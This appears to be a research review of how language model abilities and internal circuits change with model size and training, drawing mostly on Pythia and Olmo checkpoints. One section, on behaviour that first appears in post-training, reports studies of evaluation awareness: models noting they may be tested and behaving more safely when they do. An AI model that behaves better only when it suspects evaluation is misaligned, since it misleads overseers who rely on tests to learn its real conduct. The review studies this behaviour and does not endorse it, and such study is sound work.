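The arithmetic questions took the form "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. Accuracy for each first number was averaged over all the second numbers. Because Pythia's training order is public, it was possible to count how many times that first number had occurred in the model's training text up to a given checkpoint. For trivia, the people, places and things named in each question and its answer were counted instead. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent tenth of numbers and the least frequent tenth widened during training.

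Models below 1B could hardly do these tasks, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy that stays near zero can't correlate with term frequency. A researcher who had only Pythia 410M would therefore have concluded that frequency doesn't matter. The result leaves open whether only large models develop a dependence on frequency, or whether small models have it too and the test was too hard to reveal it. A test scored on probabilities would have been a better way to tell these apart.

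Biderman and colleagues used the models trained on deduplicated text, which start a second pass through that text near step 98,700. This repetition can't have caused the change at step 65,000, but it may explain some of the later widening.

An average over many tasks can also hide which tasks need a larger model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *ZhoBLiMP*, a test of Chinese grammar with 118 types of sentence pair, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher average probability per token. They trained Pythia-style models with 14M to 1.4B parameters on up to 3B tokens of Chinese books and also tested finished models from other developers.

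Overall accuracy rose from 69.9% at 14M parameters to 80.3% at 160M and 83.0% at 1.4B, with less than a point gained between 410M and 1.4B. Some fully trained models with 20B or 32B parameters did no better. Judging by this average, grammar learning appears to level off at about 410M parameters, still below the human score of 94.6%.

On sentences with quantifiers such as "more than nine" and "at least nine", however, the Pythia-style models stayed at about 50%, or chance, at every size. On the same sentences, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 31.5% at 0.5B to 71.2% at 32B. Qwen's training differs in many ways from that of the Pythia-style models, but the trend within the Qwen family suggests that models need far more than 1.4B parameters to learn this part of the grammar.

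Comparisons between model families can produce apparent effects as well as reveal real ones. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models a list of ten words and measured how much probability they put on the three most unlike each other. On one example list, that probability rose during training in Olmo 3 7B but not in Pythia 70M or 12B. They attribute the difference to Olmo 3's training text, which is about 19 times as long. The two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text length. Also, across all 16 lists, the ten most varied triplets out of 120 received a little under a tenth of the probability in both families, compared with the twelfth expected from guessing.

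### Scores that fall during training

Some scores fall and then recover during training. Liu and colleagues tested 705 checkpoints of their Chinese models, in five sizes with three random seeds each. For most kinds of sentence, accuracy barely changed over the first 100M tokens, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1B. For several kinds, it dipped at just over 100M tokens before rising again. Psychologists see the same U-shaped curve in children, who may say "went", then "goed" once they have learned the regular ending, and then "went" again.

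To find the cause, Liu and colleagues analysed one type of sentence, in which "that man will do what?" is acceptable in Chinese and "any man will do what?" is not. They measured the model's preference separately for the opening noun phrase and for the rest of the sentence. Over the first 1M tokens, the 410M model came to prefer the phrase with "any", whatever followed it, and its accuracy fell. By about 100M tokens it had switched to the correct opening and then to the correct continuation. The researchers speculate that models learn patterns within phrases first and relations across a whole sentence later. They examined only this type in detail. Their published curves average over all five sizes, so the curves don't show whether accuracy dips at the same point in a 14M model and a 1.4B model.

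In other cases the score falls and stays down. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) searched for tasks on which the Pythia models got worse during pretraining, and found eight for the 12B model. On five of these, the decline over training was steeper in the larger models. Two of the five were versions of the TruthfulQA test. The other three tasks were to give a famous phrase an unfamiliar ending, to break off a repeating pattern, and to judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome.

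The usual explanation is that in each task the most plausible next text on the web is the wrong answer, so a model that predicts web text more accurately is more likely to give it. Michaelov and colleagues connect this to the phases described above: as models grow and train on more text, they may rely more on likely word sequences, even where the task calls for something else. This explanation fits the tasks with famous phrases and repeating patterns well, but it fits the bets less obviously, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

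Small models can get worse in a different way, which Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) call saturation: performance drops late in training and then plateaus. In *Why Do Small Language Models Underperform?*, they trace this to the last step of the computation, where the network scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its list of internal numbers by a fixed table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Pythia 70M has 512 internal numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its token scores can vary in only 512 independent ways, fewer than natural text requires.

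Godey and colleagues found that models with a hidden dimension below about 1,000 tended to develop degenerate representations late in pretraining, and their scores suffered. In Pythia, this applies to the 160M model and smaller ones, while the 410M model, with a hidden dimension of 1,024, is just above the threshold. Runs with other random seeds support the pattern.

The two kinds of decline look alike on a single curve, so researchers can only tell them apart by testing several model sizes. A drop caused by better imitation of web text should be as bad or worse in larger models, while one caused by narrow internal representations should disappear. Because of saturation, the last checkpoint of a very small model isn't always the best stand-in for a large model, and a checkpoint from before the drop may represent the large model better.

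### Opposite trends behind one average

Sometimes a behaviour is present at every model size but changes in character, and a single score does not show the change. The clearest case is contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words already in the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues put four kinds of text before factual questions such as "The capital of Germany is". For this question, a related text is a true statement about another country's capital, a counterfactual text gives a wrong answer, an irrelevant text is a true statement about something else, and a random text is a single arbitrary word. Each contains a distractor, a wrong word the model might repeat.

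They measured how much the text raised the distractor's logit. The table gives the results for Pythia. The last column is the average of the four, which is the result a test that mixed them in equal parts would give.

| Pythia model | Related | Counterfactual | Irrelevant | Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 4.78 | 4.85 | 2.09 | 1.68 | 3.35 |
| 1B | 4.30 | 3.91 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 3.05 |
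| 1.4B | 4.27 | 3.63 | 2.37 | 1.91 | 3.05 |
| 2.8B | 4.21 | 2.93 | 2.59 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 6.9B | 3.40 | 2.34 | 2.69 | 2.36 | 2.70 |
| 12B | 3.69 | 2.06 | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.81 |

Between 1B and 2.8B the average hardly changes, although the pull of a false statement falls by a quarter and the pull of a random word rises by a third. Across the whole range, larger models are slightly harder to distract on average, but they are much harder to distract with false statements and easier to distract with noise.

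If nothing else in the prediction changed, a boost of 4.85 would multiply the odds of the distractor by about 128, and a boost of 2.06 by about 8. Kukreja and colleagues fitted a power law to each column, with the boost proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent b. For Pythia, b is -0.26 for counterfactual texts and +0.16 for random words. By these fits, in a model with ten times the parameters, the boost from a false statement is about 45% smaller and the boost from a random word is about 43% larger.

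A rise in one logit is an imperfect measure, though, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper also reports the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distractor, which such a shift doesn't affect, and both trends appear there too. A related text narrows the gap by 2.41 at 410M and by 0.74 at 12B, and a counterfactual text narrows it by 2.16 and 0.77. For irrelevant texts and random words, the narrowing grows with model size, from 1.89 to 2.22 and from 1.44 to 2.13 respectively.

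Random words matter less in practice than false statements. Larger models are more sensitive to random words, but on questions like these the noise almost never makes them answer wrongly. Even with a random word in the prompt, the correct answer leads that word by about 7 at 410M and about 9 at 12B. With false statements, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model favoured the false answer over the true one by 5.5, while the 13B model favoured the true one by 1.0.

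Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they have stored. Larger models can therefore better reject a false claim about Germany, but a stray "calculator" conflicts with nothing they have stored, so only the copying shows. Induction heads are an obvious candidate for the copying, but the study didn't examine any model components. It also used only finished models, so it doesn't show when the two trends separate during training.

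The split appears in both Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which divide training text among model sizes differently, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the cause.

### Behaviour that first appears in post-training

The studies described so far all concern pretraining, but some behaviour that matters for safety hardly exists at that stage. For example, a model may write in the reasoning before its answer that it might be in a test. This matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in about 3% to 6% of responses to safety tests, and the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses.

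In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used Olmo 3's checkpoints to look for the stage of training at which the model starts to consider that a request might be a test. They gave 444 harmful or adversarial requests to checkpoints of the 32B model, collected eight responses to each, and had another language model flag any reasoning that raised this possibility.

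At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning passages did so. The rate was much higher after training on example answers, then fell sharply after the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning raised it again, by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on the most realistic of the five sets of requests. Olmo 3.1 has nearly twice Olmo 3's rate. The two models differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that reinforcement learning causes the increase.

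The example answers explain the first rise fairly well. Ai2 took them from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model, and 21% of the answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. In the next stage, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model's rate fell because the preferred answers mentioned a test less often than the earlier example answers had.

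A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* objected that training on pairs should strengthen anything more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, regardless of its absolute rate, so this stage should have raised the figure. The objection seems right, and the reason for the drop remains unknown. Another commenter noted that some of the flagged passages are about a user probing the model's limits, a more ordinary suspicion than that of a formal evaluation.

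A second study covers two sizes, and its results only partly match those of the first. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty test to Olmo 3 7B and 32B at four stages and collected three responses to each prompt. A language model rated every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). The table shows the percentage of responses that scored above 0.

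| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After training on example answers | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After training on pairs of answers | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 6.1 |

Both sizes show the first rise. The fall after training on pairs appears at 7B but not at 32B, although Bharadwaj and Kirk found it at 32B. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning raised the rate more at 32B than at 7B, though two sizes are too few to call this a trend.

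Almost all of the increase is in the lowest category, "weak or ambiguous". Responses that scored 2 or 3 made up 0.53% of the 32B pretrained model's output (about 16 of 3,000) and 0.13% of the final model's (about 4 of 3,000). These results suggest that post-training makes the model hint at a test more often but doesn't make explicit statements more common.

The exact moment of the first rise is also unclear because, as with the start of word-form learning in Olmo 3, the public checkpoints begin too late. To fill this gap, *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from the Hugging Face account cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of Ai2's training on example answers and provides the model at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

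Heidari and colleagues also looked inside the network for a sign of awareness of being tested. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator, and averaged the difference in the model's internal numbers. This average difference could separate real conversations from benchmark questions to some extent in the pretrained Olmo models, before they had any habit of mentioning tests, and it did so better after training on example answers. Across the six finished models they tested, however, the strength of this signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

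## Internal mechanisms followed across sizes and checkpoints

An internal signal like the one Heidari and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 shows that a network represents a distinction, but not which components compute it or whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers identify the components that seem to compute it and disable or alter them to check. They then look for the same components in models of other sizes and at earlier checkpoints.

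### Induction heads in small and large models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, from the AI company Anthropic, set the pattern for this work. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. If a text contains "Marta Okafor", the position of "Okafor" then carries a record that "Marta" came before it. When "Marta" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This takes two layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it.

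The team had earlier read this mechanism directly from the parameters of a two-layer model with only attention heads. They could not do this for ordinary transformers, which also contain MLP blocks that process each position separately between the attention steps. For larger models they therefore defined induction heads by behaviour. They gave each model a repeated string of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass this test by relying on memorised phrases.

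"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the gap was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. The gap stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13B parameters.

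Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models, with one training run each. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and each had 200 checkpoints saved over about 10B tokens. The full-scale series had six sizes, from 13M to 13B parameters excluding embeddings, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same window in which in-context learning improved sharply, at roughly 2.5B to 5B tokens, or 1B to 3B in the small models. The change left a visible bump in the loss curve. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither the heads nor the sharp improvement.

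Two experiments on the small models gave evidence beyond this coincidence in time. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each position carried information about the previous token, which let a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models now went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. In the second, they disabled attention heads one at a time in finished and half-trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In the small models with MLP blocks, disabling induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads produced most of it, since interactions between attention and MLP blocks could also contribute.

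The team had no such ablations for the full-scale models, so they argued from continuity. The curves look alike from the smallest model to the largest, so if the mechanism changes somewhere along the way, none of their measurements detect it. They also listed reasons for doubt. With only about 15 checkpoints per model, two events can easily seem to coincide. Both could also result from a third change, such as the network learning to combine layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible at the same time. Larger models have more heads that could implement these alternatives.

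Yin and Steinhardt's later finding, that disabling induction heads does little harm in models above 1B parameters, suggests that the doubts were justified. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how loss falls over the course of any text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used tasks defined by examples in the prompt. But the 2022 paper's account of induction heads does not carry over to how large models learn tasks from examples.

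The Anthropic team found that some heads in the 13B model that passed the random-token test also did more abstract work, which hints at a link between the two kinds of in-context learning. One head moved between English, French and German versions of a sentence, drawing on the word whose meaning should come next. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The team hypothesized that the same mechanism can match tokens that are merely similar.

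### One circuit followed through Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks whole circuits across Pythia's model sizes and checkpoints, rather than a single type of component such as induction heads. Its main example is the indirect-object task, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over 70 such sentences.

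To find the circuit, they also run a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". For every connection between two components, they use gradients to estimate how much the score would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted sentence. This takes a fixed number of passes through the network, whatever its size, while testing each connection separately would be far too slow for 154 checkpoints. They rank the connections and search for the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the full model's score when every other connection carries corrupted values. The search considers at most 5% of the model's connections.

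They did this at Pythia's checkpoints for sizes from 70M to 2.8B. They also used three other tasks: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a date range with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. The circuits for the indirect-object and date tasks contain four types of attention head whose functions other researchers had already described.

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears in Pythia |
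|---|---|---|
| Induction | Copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | Soon after 2B tokens |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | About the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name to the output | 2B to 8B tokens |
| Copy suppression | Lowers a word from the prompt that the model is about to repeat | 2B to 8B tokens, at varying speeds |

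Scores on the tasks rose as these heads appeared or just afterwards. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model. The researchers measured the behaviour of these two largest models but did not search them for circuits. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the heads can form limits how fast a model of any size can learn the task.

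The Pythia models appear to form induction heads at about the same point in training, but their checkpoints are too far apart to date this precisely. The checkpoints nearest 2B tokens are at about 1.1B, 2.1B and 4.2B, so two models could form induction heads almost 2B tokens apart and still appear to do so together. The shared training schedule may also contribute to the agreement, since every size uses the same batch size and a learning-rate warm-up that ends at about 3B tokens. However, Olsson and colleagues' models changed at roughly the same point with batches about half as large and a shorter warm-up, which is evidence that the timing is not purely an artefact of Pythia's training setup. Retraining Pythia with one setting changed would test this properly.

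Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the circuit stays the same after it has formed. In the 160M model, individual heads changed roles while the model's scores barely changed. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4B tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30B, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer began to show the same behaviour.

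To test whether the algorithm survived these changes, the researchers first worked it out in the finished 160M model. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John" and toward "Mary". The name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy suppression heads make "John" a less likely output. For each step, the researchers disabled the heads responsible and divided the damage by the damage from disabling everything that could have fed the same point. A score of 100% would mean that those heads carry out the whole step.

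In every size from 160M to 2.8B, the scores stayed stable once the circuit had formed. Most were above 50%, and the name-mover and copy suppression heads scored above 70%. This is good evidence that the same steps matter throughout training, though a score just above 50% means that components missing from the description account for much of the effect. The 70M model never learned the task, so it had no circuit to test. The 160M model lacked "duplicate-token" heads, which detect any repeated word and, in larger models, help the induction heads with the first step.

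From one checkpoint to the next, circuits kept more of the same components in larger models than in the 70M and 160M ones, though the components could still change late in training, as they did on the pronoun task. Circuits also had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.9 for dates. These correlations only weakly support a general rule. If each is computed from six averages, one per model size, it must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for dates does. The uneven number of attention heads across Pythia models also adds noise.

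The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks small models can learn, which leaves little room for size to make a difference, and they expect that harder tasks with many possible solutions could behave differently. They also note that all the models belong to one family with a shared architecture and training setup, that each size has only one training run, and that the search took too much compute to find circuits in models above 2.8B parameters. Their title is therefore broader than their evidence, which shows consistency for one well-understood circuit and similar timing for a few types of attention head.

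### How many directions a representation uses

A circuit search needs a task that the model can do, but researchers can measure the overall shape of a network's representations at any checkpoint, even before the model has learned anything useful. Studies of this kind usually calculate effective rank, which estimates how many directions the representations use. If a network stores 4,096 numbers for each token but those numbers always rise and fall together, it is using only one direction out of 4,096.

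Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran thousands of texts through each model, took the final layer's list of numbers at the last token of each text, and calculated how much these lists vary along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

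If the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If there are only two directions and one has 90% of the variation, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Loss falls steadily during pretraining, but effective rank changes in three phases. It drops sharply while the learning rate is warming up, when models produce repetitive text that ignores the prompt. It then grows by a factor of two or three, and later shrinks as the variation concentrates in the leading directions. Li and colleagues found this sequence in Pythia from 160M to 12B and in OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B. In OLMo 2 7B, effective rank rose and fell again later in the model's much longer run, so the number of phases isn't fixed at three.

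During the expansion, the probabilities of Pythia models with at least 1B parameters agreed increasingly with counts of word sequences in the training text, and this agreement peaked near the end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression that followed. This order fits the phases of word prediction that Michaelov and colleagues measured from the models' outputs.

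Li and colleagues also built a linear network that sorts inputs into classes and is simple enough to analyse mathematically. It went through all three phases only when some classes were much more common than others and the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the network's width. When the researchers made the classes equally common, or gave the network at least as many dimensions as classes, the final compression disappeared. When they replaced the usual loss with squared error, the rank only rose and levelled off. This may explain why models of such different sizes share the pattern, though the toy network has none of a transformer's layers or attention, and the researchers call their findings on real models "primarily correlational".

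The word "compression" can also mislead, because the small directions that lose variation late in training still carry what Pythia 1B needs for a multiple-choice science test. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions of the model's representations, its accuracy on the test fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%.

Billa measured effective rank on each of seven sets of test prompts, covering skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, in Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B. On every set, the effective rank fell by 50% to 90% within the first 32 to 256 training steps and then partly recovered. The order of the seven sets by effective rank was identical at 160M and 410M, and nearly identical at 2.8B, with a correlation of 0.964. For six of the seven, the lowest effective rank at 2.8B was within 22% of the lowest at 160M.

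Billa concludes that a small model gives a map of a large one's training. The collapse does carry over between sizes, but the preserved ranking of prompt sets is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The sets contain 16 to 200 prompts. If each prompt contributes one list of numbers, a 16-prompt set cannot have an effective rank above 16 in a model of any size, so the number and variety of prompts will partly determine the ranking.

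A collapse in the geometry of a model's representations is also a poor predictor of a new ability on its own, despite the claim that geometry gives early warning. Pythia 2.8B scored 0% on a set of logical ordering puzzles through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Its effective rank on those prompts had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, long before the ability appeared. But the 410M model's effective rank collapsed at the same step to a similar floor (6.8 against 7.8), and that model reached 28% at best before falling to 4%.

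Effective rank counts straight directions, so it can exceed the number of coordinates needed to describe a representation that lies on a curved surface. For example, a curled ribbon extends through three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated this number of coordinates from the distances between neighbouring points. In models with 4,096 internal numbers per token, the estimates were in the tens. They peaked in the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B and four other models of similar size, and also showed a peak in a smaller and a larger Pythia model.

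In Pythia 6.9B, this dimension grew in every layer during training, and the peak sharpened. The peak was absent in untrained models and much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, so it seems to reflect something the model has learned about language. Effective rank, however, rises and then falls, so whether representations compress late in training depends on the measure, even within one model family.

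### The output layer has its own timetable

In all 32 combinations of task and size that Billa checked, his small models collapsed most in the layers nearest the output. He trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers, and these could often pick out the correct answer before the models could produce it. *Learning to Read Out* examines why a network might encode an answer but not output it.

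Researchers call the table that turns a model's internal numbers into token scores the readout, and it is learned during pretraining along with the rest of the model. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product h · w, where h is the model's internal list of numbers and w is the token's row in the table. If the logit of a correct answer rises between two checkpoints, h may have improved, w may have improved, or both, and the output alone doesn't show which.

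The researchers tested this on subject-verb agreement. In Pythia 1B at step 1,000, after "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own readout scores the wrong verb, "is", above "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same activations puts "are" first. In Pythia 6.9B, a simple classifier could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from the activations by step 512, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Using the best readout from any intermediate checkpoint left the choice at chance, so a readout that learned faster would not have been enough by itself. The activations also had to change so that the information lay along a direction a readout could use.

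Results from swapping readouts between checkpoints need careful interpretation. Replacing Pythia 1B's step-1,000 readout with the final one raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers first rotated the final readout to match the early one's orientation as closely as possible. The evidence that a later readout helps was firmer in ordinary next-token prediction. Applying the step-1,000 readout to step-256 activations cut the loss by 1.5 nats, and the benefit of a later readout remained after rotation.

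In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 1.1B to 3.4B tokens. By step 1,000, the rows of the 160M model's readout had begun to group words into recognisable categories, such as animal nouns. OLMo 2 7B showed a similar peak at 1% to 3% of its main training stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

This window overlaps the period in which induction heads appear in Pythia. Some tests that identify a type of head depend on the readout, including, according to the paper, Tigges and colleagues' head scores. A head could already be working before the readout is mature enough to show it, and these tests would then give too late a date for its appearance. Tests that look only at which tokens a head attends to, like the attention half of Olsson and colleagues' definition, avoid this problem.

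To check whether the readout's speed affects such dates, the researchers trained several 31M-parameter models on Pythia's first 10B tokens. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal value, normal, or four times normal. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 with the slow readout, step 64 with the normal one, and step 32 with the fast one. The gap between what the internal numbers held and what the model expressed also closed sooner with a faster readout. After 0.27B tokens, the model with the fast readout had a loss 1.2 nats lower than the normal model, but by the end all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Halving the warm-up had no visible effect on the timing.

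This directly shows that a behaviour can appear earlier or later with little difference in the finished model. However, the result comes from one very small model size, with one run per setting. The readout also holds about 42% of the parameters at that size, compared with 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

### When two networks use the same mechanism

Pythia 160M finds the indirect object without the duplicate-token heads that larger models use, and its name-mover head changes partway through training. The mechanism therefore differs between sizes, and even within one model, if it is defined as a list of components, but it stays nearly the same if it is defined as a series of operations. Which definition is better depends partly on how reliable the component lists are.

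Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how Pythia models copy a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They divided the vocabulary into four bands from rare to common tokens and added a mixed condition. To find the circuit for each condition, they removed connections one at a time and kept those that mattered. They ran this search three times per condition on five model sizes from 70M to 1.4B parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. On their own, these differences could suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

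But connections that the search found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70M, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between bands made no reliable difference, and even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that a network has many redundant routes and that the search finds a somewhat arbitrary subset of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

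Tigges and colleagues used another search method, so the result doesn't transfer directly to their circuits. It still makes their measurements of overlap and circuit size harder to interpret, because some of the change between checkpoints may come from the search. This problem affects their evidence for a stable algorithm less, since that evidence comes from disabling heads with known functions.

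Makou and colleagues also show that a lenient test can hide such problems. Many studies check a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it. Keeping only the connections that the search had selected lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Comparing networks on one set of prompts can also cause the opposite error, making different mechanisms look the same. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia 14M and 410M handle words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of the word predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. Distances in the 14M model explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and those in the 410M model explained 52%. Both models had attention heads that drew strongly on the word before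 "lamb", and these heads developed as the scores improved.

The researchers then varied the sentences. When they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the 14M model's two main heads shifted its attention to the inserted words, so it had mostly been following whatever token came just before. The other continued to draw on "friendly". When the clue was a verb instead of an adjective, different heads in the 14M model picked it up. The 410M model had several heads that picked up the clue in all these versions. On the original sentences alone, the two models would have seemed to use the same kind of head.

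Disabling heads also gave different results at the two sizes. In the 14M model, disabling the two main heads lowered its score by about a fifth, after subtracting the drop from disabling comparison heads. In the 410M model, the average effect was about 30 times smaller and had vanished by the last layer. The larger model has 384 heads instead of 24, so other heads can presumably compensate. A small effect from disabling one head in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the head does something else.

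Components can become more general during training as well as with size. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked neurons, the individual units in MLP blocks, in the multilingual BLOOM models. For 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", they measured in several languages how well each neuron's activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. At step 1,000 of training BLOOM 560M, mostly different neurons responded to a concept in different languages. By step 400,000 the overlap was much greater, and the key findings also held for the 7.1B model.

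To test whether the model uses these shared neurons, Riemenschneider and Frank identified neurons for a concept from Spanish text and artificially activated them. Late in training, this made the model write English text about the concept. The same neuron can therefore represent a concept in one language early in training and in more than one language later.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the best evidence that large models can use the same algorithm for in-context learning with different heads. Gao and Gao gave models up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints, followed by an unlabelled sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence into the label after it. About ninety heads in later layers compare the type of the new sentence with these records and copy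 the labels that match. About two dozen other heads suppress the most recent label, which prevents the model from simply repeating it.

The heads that copy the labels are in effect induction heads that match a type of sentence instead of an exact token, as Olsson and colleagues had conjectured for large models. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so an answer that leads by 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. Yin and Steinhardt's method of disabling heads would therefore show that such a group is important only if it disabled enough of the group's heads together.

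Gao and Gao found the same computation in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, though different attention heads fill each role. They also found the same parts in models of one family from 0.6B to 8B parameters. The task has only two labels and short sentences, so the agreement may not hold for longer or more complicated tasks.

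## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models learned the indirect-object task more slowly than several smaller ones. Very large models may learn this task more slowly in general, but Pythia has only one training run at each of those sizes, so the difference may be due to chance. Most comparisons across model sizes have this weakness.

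Randomness sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training text. The random seed usually fixes both, so the same recipe with another seed produces a different network. To know how much of the difference between a 160M and a 410M model comes from size, a researcher needs to know how much two 160M models trained with different seeds would differ.

### Fifty runs of small Pythia models

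Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), changing only the random seed. With the original run at each size, that makes 50 runs. The 45 new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints in total, saved on the same schedule as the original suite. The training software shuffles whole documents before it cuts them into passages, so each run trains on passages that no other run uses.

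Most runs followed the same course. Larger models scored higher on multiple-choice tests, and runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict parts of speech, sentiment and other properties of the text from the models' internal numbers. The classifiers' scores started to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the models' answers moved steadily closer to their answers at the end of training.

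The classifier results followed very similar curves at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the measure. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the stability of small models strongly indicates that of larger ones. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because curves that start at chance, climb and level off will correlate highly whatever the cause. The measure with the 0.94 correlation, which tracks how much the classifiers change from one checkpoint to the next, also roughly follows the learning rate, which has the same schedule at every size.

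Runs that score alike can still answer differently. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two models for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

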